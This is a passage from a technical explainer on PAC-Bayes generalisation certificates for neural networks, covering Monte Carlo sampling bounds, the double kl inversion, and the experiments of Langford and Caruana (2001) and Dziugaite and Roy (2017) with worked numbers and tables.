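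The best stake depends on the draws themselves, and choosing it afterwards adds a term of about ½ log(πm). Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, describe the result as a tight, implicit version of empirical Bernstein. With their formula, 10,000 draws with a standard deviation of 0.005 give an allowance of about 0.0010, against 0.0014 from Maurer and Pontil's bound. The interval is also valid for all m at the same time, so one can stop drawing as soon as the allowance is small enough, whereas the other bounds require m to be fixed in advance.

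Jang and colleagues developed the method for a different step, generalising from training data to unseen data. They keep the kl inversion for the average over weights. Their bound is harder to estimate by sampling than the ordinary one because it requires averaging the logarithm of the gambler's money, which has no upper limit. They therefore split the draws into several groups and use the result from the most cautious group. They suggest n² as a reasonable group size, which is 3.6 billion draws per group for 60,000 training examples. Their experiments use small synthetic problems.

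No published certificate for a neural network appears to use empirical Bernstein, an exact binomial limit or a betting-based interval for the weight draws. This is probably because the allowance of 0.0014 is already small beside the bounds, which were between 0.16 and 0.22 in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, so reducing it would hardly have changed the result. These methods could still save computing time, since they would need only a fifteenth of the draws. That would cut the 110-hour runs in the 2024 thesis to roughly seven hours.

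### Conditions on the draws

All of these bounds assume that the draws are independent and come from Q itself. Independent draws are easy to make from a Gaussian Q, but much harder to make from a distribution that can be sampled only with a Markov chain, where each draw depends on the one before. If the draws come from a distribution that only resembles Q, more sampling does not remove the resulting error. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, study averages of functions with a limited slope, estimated with draws from a substitute distribution. One of their error bounds includes the KL divergence between the two distributions as a separate term that does not depend on the number of draws.

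The draws must also come after Q is final. Training usually draws fresh weights at every step and then moves Q so that those weights do better. Reusing them for the certificate would tend to make A too low, because Q would be overfitted to the weight draws, as it can be to training examples. Drawing fresh weights takes only computing time, so this step is much easier than the one from training data to unseen data, where a fresh sample means collecting new examples.

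The third condition is that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The error rate meets this condition, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not, because it grows without limit as the probability that the network gives to the correct label approaches zero. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore keep that probability at or above 0.00001, which limits the loss to 11.5 and allows it to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An allowance of 0.001 on the rescaled loss then corresponds to 0.0115 on the original one.

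### Choosing among several posteriors

Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, the sampling bound holds only for one posterior fixed before the draws. The lowest estimate among many posteriors is likely to be too low by chance. If someone quotes the lowest of K estimates L̂(Q), a union bound requires each bound to hold with failure probability δ′/K, which changes log(2/δ′) to log(2K/δ′) in the kl form. Maurer and Pontil give the corresponding empirical Bernstein bound, with the same change in both terms.

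At an average of 0.027 and with 150,000 draws for each posterior, the allowance rises only slightly, from 0.0014 to 0.0019 for K = 100 and to 0.0021 for K = 600. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues make a similar calculation for the PAC-Bayes bound, which needs its own correction when the candidates have different priors. With C combinations of settings and 30,000 examples in the bound, the correction adds at most log(C)/30,000 to the right-hand side, which is only 0.0006 even for 42 million combinations.

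Computing time is the greater burden, and a two-stage search avoids most of it. The first stage compares the candidates with few or no draws and picks a winner. The second makes a large set of fresh draws for the winner alone. Because the winner is fixed before those draws, they can use the full δ′. The 2024 thesis searched this way without any sampling, at 25 minutes per run, and made the time-consuming draws only for the final certificates. Langford and Caruana had no difficulty with as few as 100 draws when looking for a distribution whose training error was one percentage point above that of the original network. In a certificate, however, 100 draws would leave an allowance of several percentage points by the kl form.

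The same accounting applies when several numbers are reported for a single posterior. Ariq and colleagues divide δ′ among all the quantities they estimate by sampling. Anyone who wants certificates for the error rate and the cross-entropy to hold simultaneously has to do the same.

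## How are the sampling error and the PAC-Bayes bound combined into one number?

The Chernoff bound gives an upper limit on the empirical Gibbs risk L̂(Q) from m weight draws. To compute a risk certificate, one substitutes this upper limit for L̂(Q) in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which then gives a limit on the Gibbs risk L(Q). Langford and Caruana introduced this procedure in 2001, and later work on neural networks has mostly kept it.

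### One inversion inside the other

Once training has ended, draw m networks from Q and compute their average training error A. Let U be the upper limit on L̂(Q) that the Chernoff bound in kl form gives, and let c be the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, as before. The certificate is kl⁻¹(U|c), with U in the place of L̂(Q). Written out, it is

L(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹( A | log(2/δ′)/m ) | ( KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n ),

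and it holds with probability at least 1−δ−δ′.

Replacing L̂(Q) with U is safe because kl⁻¹(q|c) never falls when q rises. If p is the largest value with kl(q‖p) ≤ c, moving q up towards p makes the two coins more alike, so kl(q‖p) shrinks and p still satisfies the inequality. The largest value that satisfies it is then at least p. An overestimate of L̂(Q) can therefore loosen the certificate but not invalidate it. Using A instead could invalidate it, because A can easily fall below L̂(Q).

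The training set may be unrepresentative, which has probability at most δ, or the weight draws may give too low an estimate of Q's error, which has probability at most δ′ for any training set and any resulting Q. By a union bound, the probability that at least one of these happens is at most δ+δ′. The two events don't need to be independent, which matters because Q depends on the data and the draws depend on Q. Langford and Caruana split the total failure probability equally between the two events. Dziugaite and Roy used δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01, so their certificates hold with probability at least 96.5%.

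### A network worked through

One of the networks in Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 experiments has a single hidden layer of 600 ReLU units and separates the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. It was trained on n = 55,000 images and has a KL divergence of 5,144. The training error reported for its Gibbs predictor, 0.028, is already the upper limit U from 150,000 draws, so the average A over those draws must have been about 0.0266.

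The logarithm log(2√n/δ) is 9.8, so c = 5,153.8/55,000 = 0.0937. The next step is to find the p at which kl(0.028‖p) reaches 0.0937. Dziugaite and Roy do this with five steps of Newton's method, starting from the square-root formula U + √(c/2). Here the method starts at 0.244 and reaches 0.167 after one step and 0.1607 after two, after which the fourth decimal no longer changes. Because kl(q‖p) is convex in p, Newton's method approaches the solution from above, so stopping early would still give a valid bound.

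The published certificate is 0.161. Dziugaite and Roy used an older form of the theorem, with log(n/δ) divided by n−1, and they also accounted for choosing the prior's variance after seeing the data. They allowed only variances of the form 0.1·exp(−j/100) with j a whole number, and gave the bound for the j-th variance a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), so that the probabilities sum to δ over all j. If the variance stayed near its starting value, j was about 370 and the logarithms came to about 27 instead of 9.8. That raises c to 0.0940 and the certificate from 0.1607 to 0.1610.

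The formulas that people use in place of the exact inverse would have given much weaker certificates for the same network:

| Formula, with q = 0.028 and c = 0.0937 | Result |
|---|---|
| kl⁻¹(q\|c) | 0.161 |
| q + c + √(2qc) | 0.194 |
| (√(q + c/2) + √(c/2))² | 0.240 |
| q + √(c/2) | 0.244 |

The second row is a bound that García-Pérez and colleagues proposed in 2025, and the third is the "quadratic" bound of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The value in the last row is 50% larger than the value in the first, although both use the same information.

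### Where the 0.161 comes from

Starting from A and adding the other ingredients one after another divides the certificate as follows.

| Ingredient | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average training error of the drawn networks | 0.0266 |
| KL divergence | 0.1312 |
| Confidence term log(2√n/δ) | 0.0002 |
| Sampling allowance | 0.0027 |
| Certificate | 0.1607 |

The KL divergence accounts for more than four fifths of the total. The predictor's error on test images was about 0.034, so nearly all of that contribution is looseness in the bound rather than overfitting.

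The sampling allowance was only 0.0014 before the second inversion, which almost doubled it. García-Pérez and colleagues give the derivative of the kl inverse, which explains this. With p = kl⁻¹(q|c), a small increase in q raises p by a factor of

( log((1−q)/(1−p)) − log(q/p) ) / ( (1−q)/(1−p) − q/p ),

which is 1.9 here. A small increase in c raises p by a factor of 1 over the same denominator, which is 1.02. The factor for q grows without limit as q approaches zero. If none of the 150,000 networks had made a mistake, the allowance of 0.000035 would have added about 0.0003 to the certificate, eight times its own size. That is still negligible, because the allowance shrinks much faster than the factor grows.

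Fewer draws would have cost more. The next table keeps A at 0.0266 and changes only m.

| Draws m | Upper limit U on L̂(Q) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.169 |
| 150,000 | 0.028 | 0.161 |
| No sampling error | 0.027 | 0.158 |

A thousand draws would have given a certificate well below 50%, the error rate of guessing. Beyond 150,000 draws, taking more would barely lower the certificate. Removing the sampling error would lower it only as much as reducing the KL divergence by about 145, which is less than 3%. The failure probabilities matter even less because they enter through logarithms. Making both ten times smaller would raise the certificate from 0.1607 to 0.1612.

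### Why the drawn networks cannot serve as the posterior

The inner inversion seems avoidable. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior, so one could use the uniform distribution over the m sampled networks as the posterior. Its empirical Gibbs risk is exactly A, so no sampling allowance would be needed.

The obstacle is the KL divergence. A continuous prior gives any finite set of weight vectors probability zero, so the divergence between a posterior on such a set and the prior is infinite. It is also infinite if only part of the posterior lies where the prior has no probability. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, gives the example of a learner that estimates the mean of a normal distribution by averaging its data. The output is a single point, and the ordinary bound is infinite for every possible prior. The paper's own bound, which splits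 the data into blocks, stays finite here. But it limits the error averaged over training sets, and computing it requires some knowledge of the distribution that produced the data, so it cannot replace the certificate for a particular trained network.

A discrete prior can make the divergence finite. *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality* (2021) shows this for an ensemble of N networks. The prior must be a list of weight vectors with probabilities, and the list must contain all N networks. The divergence is then the average of log(1/P(w)) over the N networks, minus log N. Since a computer stores weights with finite precision, such a prior always exists in principle, but the divergence is far too large. If the allowed values for each weight are one posterior standard deviation apart, which is a coarse grid, rounding the 150,000 networks to this grid gives a divergence that exceeds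 KL(Q‖P) by about 1.42 for every weight, minus log(150,000), which is 12. With 471,600 weights and biases, the excess is about 669,000, c is above 12, and the bound is 100%. The excess is this large because the list must specify every weight precisely, while KL(Q‖P) is small because Q leaves most weights imprecise.

*Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) compares the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance stays finite even as a posterior collapses to a point. However, it generally controls only the averages of functions with a limited slope, and a network's error rate jumps as its weights change.

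Someone who prefers to store the m networks and pick one at random for each prediction can still get a guarantee with one more step. The risk of that predictor is the average of m independent risks, each with mean L(Q). By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds L(Q) by more than 0.004 with probability at most 1% if m = 150,000. If m = 1,000, the margin is 0.048. We add this 1% to δ and δ′ to get the total failure probability.

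### The draws made during training

Training also draws weights at random, for a different purpose. To improve Q, gradient descent needs to know how the average loss changes with the means and standard deviations of the weights, and that average is as hard to compute as L̂(Q). The usual solution is the reparameterised gradient, also called the pathwise gradient. Write each random weight as

W = μ + σV,

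where V is a standard normal variable. All the randomness is now in V, whose distribution does not depend on μ or σ, so for a smooth loss the slope of the average equals the average of the slopes. A single draw of V therefore gives an unbiased estimate. With g for the slope of the loss at W, the estimate is g for the mean and gV for the standard deviation.

Suppose one weight has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the loss is W². The average loss is μ² + σ², so its true slopes with respect to μ and σ are 2 and 1. A draw of V = 1 gives W = 1.5 and slope estimates of 3 and 3. A draw of V = −1 gives W = 0.5 and estimates of 1 and −1. Both pairs of estimates are well off, but they average to exactly 2 and 1. Ordinary backpropagation already computes g, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say such a step takes at most twice the computation of a normal one. They store σ as log(1 + exp(ρ))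 and train ρ, which keeps σ positive.

Dziugaite and Roy took 200,000 such steps for the network above, each with one fresh draw of all the weights. That is more draws than they made for the certificate, but hardly any two came from the same distribution, because Q moved after every step. They didn't have to bound the error from these draws, because the PAC-Bayes bound holds for all Q at once. A noisy gradient can only lead to a worse Q, which makes the certificate higher.

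Systematic errors in training also leave the bound valid. The quadratic objective of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues puts the loss of a single draw under a square root, and since the average of a square root differs from the square root of the average, the gradient is slightly biased. Dziugaite and Roy trained on the square-root formula instead of the exact inverse. Near their final Q, that formula weights the KL term, relative to the training error, about 2.2 times as heavily as the exact certificate does. Their training therefore probably kept the KL divergence lower than was best for the certificate, though the size of this effect is uncertain because they trained on the logistic loss instead of the error rate. Either way, 0.161 is a valid bound for their final Q.

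The draws for the certificate have no such protection. If their average is too low, the error carries into the final number, and no later step would reveal it.

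## What did Langford and Caruana find in 2001?

Langford and Caruana applied sampling and a PAC-Bayes bound together to networks with two hidden units, trained on 100 or 200 examples. Their bounds were loose, but far lower than the best ones then available for such networks.

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, Langford and Caruana bounded the error of a distribution of networks around the one they had trained, rather than the error of the trained network itself, which explains the title. The resulting Gibbs predictor, which they call a stochastic neural network, is the trained network with fresh Gaussian noise added to every weight for each prediction. They describe this as a new division of labour, in which the experimenter does more computing after training and the theorem gives a tighter bound. The extra computing can be applied to any trained network, however it was trained.

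The bound doesn't apply to the trained network without a further assumption. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, explains this for linear classifiers, where a majority vote over the noisy versions makes the same predictions as the original. The bound then covers the original classifier only if voting doesn't raise the error rate. Langford thinks this may hold in practice, although it is not true in general.

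### Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights

The combination of noisy weights and a KL penalty is older than the PAC-Bayes theorems. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, treated learning as a problem of sending a short message. The sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and the receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, then the corrections to its outputs. If the weights take more bits to send than they save in corrections, the network is too complex for the data.

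Adding noise to weights reduces the number of bits needed to send them. Suppose that a weight has a distribution Q, and that the sender and receiver have agreed on a distribution P for coding it. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from Q and transmits it. Once the receiver also has the corrections, it knows all the data, so it can run the same learning algorithm, reconstruct Q and recover the random bits. Because the receiver recovers these bits, Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the message length, which leaves, on average, exactly KL(Q‖P) for the weight. They trained the mean and variance of every weight to minimise the total length of the weights and the corrections, where the length of the corrections depends on the expected squared error.

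Langford and Caruana used networks with one hidden layer and linear output units, so they could compute the expected squared error without sampling during training. This error depends only on the mean and variance of each output, and a table prepared in advance gives the means and variances for the hidden units. The same method doesn't work for a classifier's error rate, which depends on the whole distribution of the output.

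Dziugaite and Roy point out that when the training error is close to zero, the PAC-Bayes bound is roughly L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/n, which has the same form as Hinton and van Camp's objective. But Hinton and van Camp did not compute a bound on the error on new data, and their KL term would have needed changes before it could be used in one, because they fitted the mean and variance of P to the trained weights. They called the result "a funny kind of prior" and ignored the bits needed to send those two numbers.

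### From a trained network to a distribution

Langford and Caruana's posterior Q gives each weight an independent normal distribution centred on its trained value μⱼ, with standard deviation sⱼ. Their prior P has mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every weight. At the σ that minimises the KL divergence, the divergence equals the sum of log(σ/sⱼ) over all the weights. A weight whose noise is a tenth as wide as the prior adds 2.3, and one whose noise is half as wide adds 0.7. The method therefore looks for the most noise that can be added to each weight without harming the predictions.

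Langford and Caruana set each weight's variance by raising it until noise in that weight alone lowers the training accuracy by a set amount, such as 5 percentage points. Noise in all the weights at once would lower accuracy much more, so they then multiply all the variances by a single factor below 1, chosen so that the network with noise in every weight loses only the same amount.

Langford and Caruana used between 100 and 1,000 draws to estimate the training error of this network. With 1,000 draws, δ′ = 0.01 and an average error of 10%, the kl form of the Chernoff bound adds 3.4 percentage points to that average.

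Langford and Caruana used the union bound over a list of possible values of σ, which Dziugaite and Roy later reused, so that they could choose σ after seeing the data. Choosing the twentieth value on the list adds 6.5 to the KL divergence. That is negligible with 55,000 examples, but with 100 it adds 0.066 to the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

The search is crude because it treats each weight as if the others had no noise, then corrects for this with a single factor. A poor Q can raise the bound but can't invalidate it.

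### Two small tasks

In the synthetic task, the label is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Of the 25 inputs, 24 are pure noise and one is a normal variable with variance 1 whose mean is the label. The two classes overlap, so even the best classifier errs on 15.9% of new examples. A single unit could reach that rate, but Langford and Caruana used two hidden units so that the network could overfit. This gives 52 weights (not counting biases) for 100 training examples. Of these, 48 come from the noise inputs, and a good posterior would give them a large variance.

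The other task used ADULT, a set of census records from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The network had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It again had two hidden units. Langford and Caruana trained it on only 200 records because preliminary tests had shown that a network this small overfits ADULT only when the sample is small.

| | Synthetic task | ADULT |
|---|---|---|
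| Training examples | 100 | 200 |
| Training accuracy given up | 5 points | 1 point |
| Test accuracy lost | less than 5 points | about 0.5 points |
| Training length at which the bound is lowest | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Training length at which the test error is lowest | 6,000 | 18,000 |

The training length is the number of examples shown to the network, counting repeats. Langford and Caruana found similar results when they swapped the 5 points and the 1 point between the tasks, and when they used somewhat smaller and larger training samples.

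Langford and Caruana were surprised that the noise reduced accuracy less on new data than on the training data. The drop was probably smaller on new data because some of the training accuracy came from overfitting, and losing that part did not affect new examples.

### How tight the bounds were

For comparison, Langford and Caruana computed the best bound they knew of for the trained network itself, by Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko. This bound depends on the size of the weights and on the margin, which is how far the network's output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The bound for the noisy network was two to three orders of magnitude lower.

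That ratio makes the gain look larger than it was. The margin bound was about 100, or 10,000%, whereas the inverse of the binary kl cannot exceed 1. Langford and Caruana call the comparison not quite fair for this reason. The margin bound also contains a constant whose value nobody had worked out, which they had to guess. The number of examples each bound needs is a better basis for comparison. The margin bound shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so a value of 100 falls below 1 only with at least 10,000 times as many examples. For the synthetic task, that would be a million examples.

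Langford and Caruana judged their bound by what they call its complexity, the KL divergence plus the logarithmic terms. On the synthetic task, the complexity grew during training but stayed well below 100, the number of training examples, so they called the bound nonvacuous. This is a weak standard for a task with two classes, where random guessing is wrong only 50% of the time. If the noisy network has a training error of 10% on 100 examples, a complexity of 40 gives a bound of 52% and a complexity of 80 gives 70%. Langford and Caruana show their bounds only as curves, which stay below 80% on the synthetic task and below 60% on ADULT, where always predicting the lower income would be wrong for only about a quarter of the people. The experiments therefore showed that a bound below 100% was possible with very few examples, but did not clearly show that the bound could prove the network had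 learned something.

Langford and Caruana write that the bound is not perfectly tight, and they suggest two improvements. One is to move the means of the weights while searching for the variances. The other is to use the network's symmetries. For example, swapping the two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, and a posterior spread over both versions of the network can have a smaller KL divergence. With two hidden units, however, this symmetry lowers the divergence by at most log 2, or about 0.7.

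They also varied the amount of training accuracy given up, between 0 and 10 points. More noise always lowered the complexity but raised the training error, so the bound was lowest at an intermediate amount of noise. They concluded that 1 and 5 points were both reasonable, though 5 might be more than necessary.

The bound might also be used to decide when to stop training. As training continues, the training error falls and the complexity rises, so the bound falls and then rises again. The margin bound had no such minimum. Langford and Caruana say that the minimum weakly predicts where overfitting starts. The prediction was indeed weak, since stopping at the minimum would have meant training twice as long as was best on the synthetic task and two-thirds as long as was best on ADULT. The minimum was in the same place on both tasks although the best stopping points differed by a factor of three,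 so it may have had little to do with overfitting.

Sampling error was not the main reason the bound was loose. Langford's 2005 tutorial applies a PAC-Bayes bound to support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier for which the average over the weights can be calculated exactly, without sampling. On eight data sets of 145 to 1,428 examples, the bounds were low enough to be informative but not as tight as ordinary confidence limits from held-out test data, even when the PAC-Bayes bound used all the data and the test-set method held out 30% of them.

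### Why the method does not scale

Sensitivity analysis requires a separate search for every weight. If each search tries ten variances with 100 draws each, the network with 52 weights needs 52,000 evaluations of the training error. Dziugaite and Roy's network, with 471,600 weights and biases, would need about 470 million, each on 55,000 images.

The main problem, as Dziugaite and Roy describe it, is that a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error in a network with far more weights than examples. Testing weights one at a time therefore does not show which groups of them matter, and faster computers would not solve this.

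Suppose that 100 hidden sigmoid units all compute the same useful feature and another 100 contribute nothing. Each unit's output always lies between 0 and 1, so however much noise one adds to the weights leading into one useful unit, the other 99 still provide the feature and hardly any prediction changes. The search therefore allows these weights as much noise as the weights of the useless units. But with that much noise in all 100 useful units at once, the feature disappears. The common factor must then shrink every variance, including those of the useless units, until the useful units work again. This makes the useless units' weights far more precise than necessary, which increases the KL divergence.

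This can hardly happen in a network with two hidden units, because there are too few units to stand in for one another. Larger networks need a method that accounts for how the weights work together, so Dziugaite and Roy adjusted all the means and variances at once by gradient descent on the bound.

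## What did Dziugaite and Roy find in 2017?

Dziugaite and Roy adjusted all the means and variances at once and obtained certificates between 16% and 22% for networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, trained on 55,000 images. To their knowledge, nobody had previously computed a nonvacuous bound for a trained network with more weights than examples. The networks' error rates were about 3%, so the certificates were loose, but they were well below the 50% error rate of guessing.

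### Networks that can memorise

The experiments were a response to a puzzle raised by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with a random label on every image. One network with 1.6 million weights fitted every training label both times. It classified 86% of new images correctly after training on the true labels, but only 10%, the rate of guessing, after training on the random ones. The networks could even fit images made of random noise.

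Because of this result, a bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples can't guarantee an error below 90% on new images, even for the true labels. Such a bound has the same value for true and random labels, and it must hold for the random ones, where the training error is 0% and the error on new images is 90%. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained network, have the same limitation because uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels.

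Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. For 55,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 110,784 weights. The smallest network in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments had almost three times as many.

A common answer to the puzzle is that training tends to find simple networks among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts rely on a property of one model, such as small weights, and no theorem connects that property to low error on new data. Dziugaite and Roy had set a similar standard in 2017, holding that a property of the trained network explains its success only if a theorem uses it to derive a nonvacuous bound.

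### Training the distribution

Dziugaite and Roy used MNIST and merged its ten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. Training had two stages. The first was ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. The starting weights w₀ were drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at ±0.08. SGD then made 20 passes through the data, and the resulting networks made almost no errors on the training images.

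In the second stage, each weight got its own normal distribution, centred at first on its trained value. Its initial variance was the absolute value of the weight. Dziugaite and Roy then ran gradient descent on

average logistic loss under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + logarithmic terms) / (2(n−1)) ).

The logistic loss of one example is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))/log 2, where f(x) is the network's output and y is the label, −1 or +1. It is smooth and never smaller than the error it replaces. The first term of the objective rises when noise in the weights makes predictions worse. The second term falls when the weights' means move towards the prior's and their variances grow towards the prior's. Gradient descent adjusted the means, the variances and the prior's single variance λ together.

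Each step used all the training images and a new random draw of the whole network. After 200,000 steps, Dziugaite and Roy fixed Q. They then computed the certificate from 150,000 draws, using the two inversions described earlier, with 96.5% confidence.

### Why the prior is centred on the starting weights

Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on w₀, the random weights SGD started from, whereas Langford and Caruana had centred theirs on zero. The theorem allows this because w₀ does not depend on the training examples.

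The choice matters because the KL divergence contains the squared distance between the means of Q and P, divided by 2λ. For the network with 600 hidden units, w₀ is typically about 24 from the origin. At the initial prior variance of exp(−6), or 0.0025, centring the prior on zero would add about 118,000 to the KL divergence from that distance alone. Divided by 55,000 examples, this term gives a bound of at least 88%. It comes entirely from random numbers that the computer drew before training. Further optimisation would reduce it somewhat, for instance by moving the means of unimportant weights to zero.

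With the prior centred at w₀, the distance penalty in the divergence depends on how far training moved the weights. The total divergence for this network was 5,144, so if λ stayed near its initial value, the mean of Q can be at most about 5 units from w₀. Dziugaite and Roy chose w₀ because a random start breaks some of the symmetries between interchangeable hidden units.

Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, tested which part of the method tightens the bounds. The networks had two hidden layers of 300 units and were trained on MNIST with ten, five or two classes, and the mean of Q was kept at the SGD solution. In the simplest version, P and Q have the same variance for every weight, so the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2λ. Moving the centre of the prior from zero to w₀ made the bounds nonvacuous.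 Learning a separate variance for every weight then improved them very little. This was partly due to the optimiser, since a formula for the variances based on a quadratic approximation of the loss gave bounds that were 5–10% better. On CIFAR10 all the bounds were vacuous, even with two classes.

### The certificates

The table lists the networks by size. The last row is a control with random labels.

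| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper bound on VC dimension | KL divergence | Test error, SGD network | Test error, Gibbs predictor | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 26 million | 5,791 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 26 million | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 66 million | 6,534 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 56 million | 5,977 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
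| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 26 million | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous (1.352) |

The certificates grow slowly with the size of the network. The largest network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its KL divergence is only 48% higher. Most weights in the larger networks must therefore have stayed close to their prior distributions, adding almost nothing to the KL divergence.

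The certificates are still five to six times the test error of the Gibbs predictor. They also rank the networks badly, so they don't help in choosing an architecture here. The network with three hidden layers had the lowest test error after SGD but the second-highest certificate, while the one with a single hidden layer of 600 units had the lowest certificate and tied for the highest test error. The differences in test error are small, however.

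A test set gives a much better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. Dziugaite and Roy report that Chernoff bounds from held-out data were consistently around 3%. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the kl form gives 2.2% for the SGD network with 600 hidden units and 3.9% for the corresponding Gibbs predictor. But the PAC-Bayes bound was meant to identify a property of the trained network that explains why its error is low, which a test result can't do.

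The theorem covers only the Gibbs predictor, which made about twice as many errors as the SGD network. The second stage also moved the mean of Q away from the SGD network's weights, which Dziugaite and Roy say was necessary to get bounds this low.

### Older bounds on the same networks

A bound based on the VC dimension is uninformative until the number of examples exceeds that dimension. For the network with 600 hidden units, the best known upper bound on the dimension, calculated with a formula from Peter Bartlett, is 26 million, about 470 times the number of training images. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers is at most a constant times W·L·log W, and that for some networks it is at least a constant times W·L·log(W/L).

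Sharper theorems based on VC dimension would not be enough, because the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights. With 72 hidden units, the first layer alone has 56,448 weights, more than the number of training images.

Bounds based on the size of the weights were more promising than bounds based on their number. Many researchers believed that these bounds explained generalisation at least qualitatively, and that SGD kept the weights small without explicit regularisation. Dziugaite and Roy tested a bound based on the path norm. For a network with one hidden layer, this norm multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the products. With the usual random initialisation, the bound was vacuous before training began, so they reduced the initial standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.0001. The bound still rose above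 100% within the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below that of guessing.

They also tried penalising the path norm during training. This kept the bound below 100% only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at about 20% or 30%, and even then the bound was no better than the error rate of guessing. These experiments show that a theory can seem to explain generalisation without proving that it occurs in a particular case, though they do not show that every bound based on weight size must fail.

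### The random-label control

Dziugaite and Roy also trained the network with 600 hidden units on labels chosen by coin tosses. SGD needed 120 passes instead of 20, but it brought the training error down to 0.7%. The error on new images was 50.8%, close to the 50% expected with random labels.

They then optimised the bound for this network, with a smaller step size and 500,000 steps. The Gibbs predictor's training error rose to 11.2%, and the KL divergence was 201,131, about 39 times as high as with the true labels. The square-root term alone is then √(201,131/(2 × 54,999)), or 1.352, which is the number they report. The exact inverse, which cannot exceed 1, would have given about 99%.

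The control, a network trained on random labels, used the same architecture, images and number of examples as the network trained on the true labels. A bound that depends only on these things would be the same for both networks. The PAC-Bayes bound was 16% with the true labels and vacuous with random labels, because memorising random labels required a Q much farther from the prior.

The value 1.352 is also high partly because the optimiser failed to find the best Q. Dziugaite (2018), in *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning*, points out that the ideal result was Q = P, with a training error near 50% and a divergence near zero. This would have given a bound of about 51%, which is almost exactly right for a predictor that can only guess. Gradient descent started from a network that had memorised the labels and did not reach this solution. A high value can therefore mean either that the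 network has learned nothing or that the search for Q went badly, whereas a low value is valid however Q was found.

### Large regions of good weights

Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD succeeds only where a fairly large region of almost equally good weights surrounds the solution. A wide Q with a low training error is direct evidence of such a region. The solution is then called a flat minimum, meaning that the training loss stays low when the weights change. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise well because one can describe their weights with little precision, much as in Hinton and van Camp's coding argument. The KL divergence measures that precision, and the PAC-Bayes theorem uses it to bound the error.

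"Large" is relative here. If Q were the prior restricted to some region, the divergence would be the logarithm of one over the region's prior probability. A divergence of 5,144 would then mean that a random draw from the prior lands in the region with probability 10⁻²²³⁴. That is tiny, but large enough for a nonvacuous bound with 55,000 examples. For the random labels, the probability is 10⁻⁸⁷³⁵⁰.

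The region should also contain the SGD solution if it is to explain anything about SGD. Dziugaite and Roy checked this by measuring the SGD solution's distance from the mean of Q, in units of Q's standard deviations, and comparing it with the distances of 10,000 networks drawn from Q. For every network trained on true labels, the SGD solution was closer to the mean than all 10,000 draws. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a typical draw of 471,000 independent weights is √471,000, or about 690, standard deviations from the mean. The SGD solution would be closer than that even if almost every weight had moved by nearly one standard deviation. With random labels, the weights moved considerably during the second stage.

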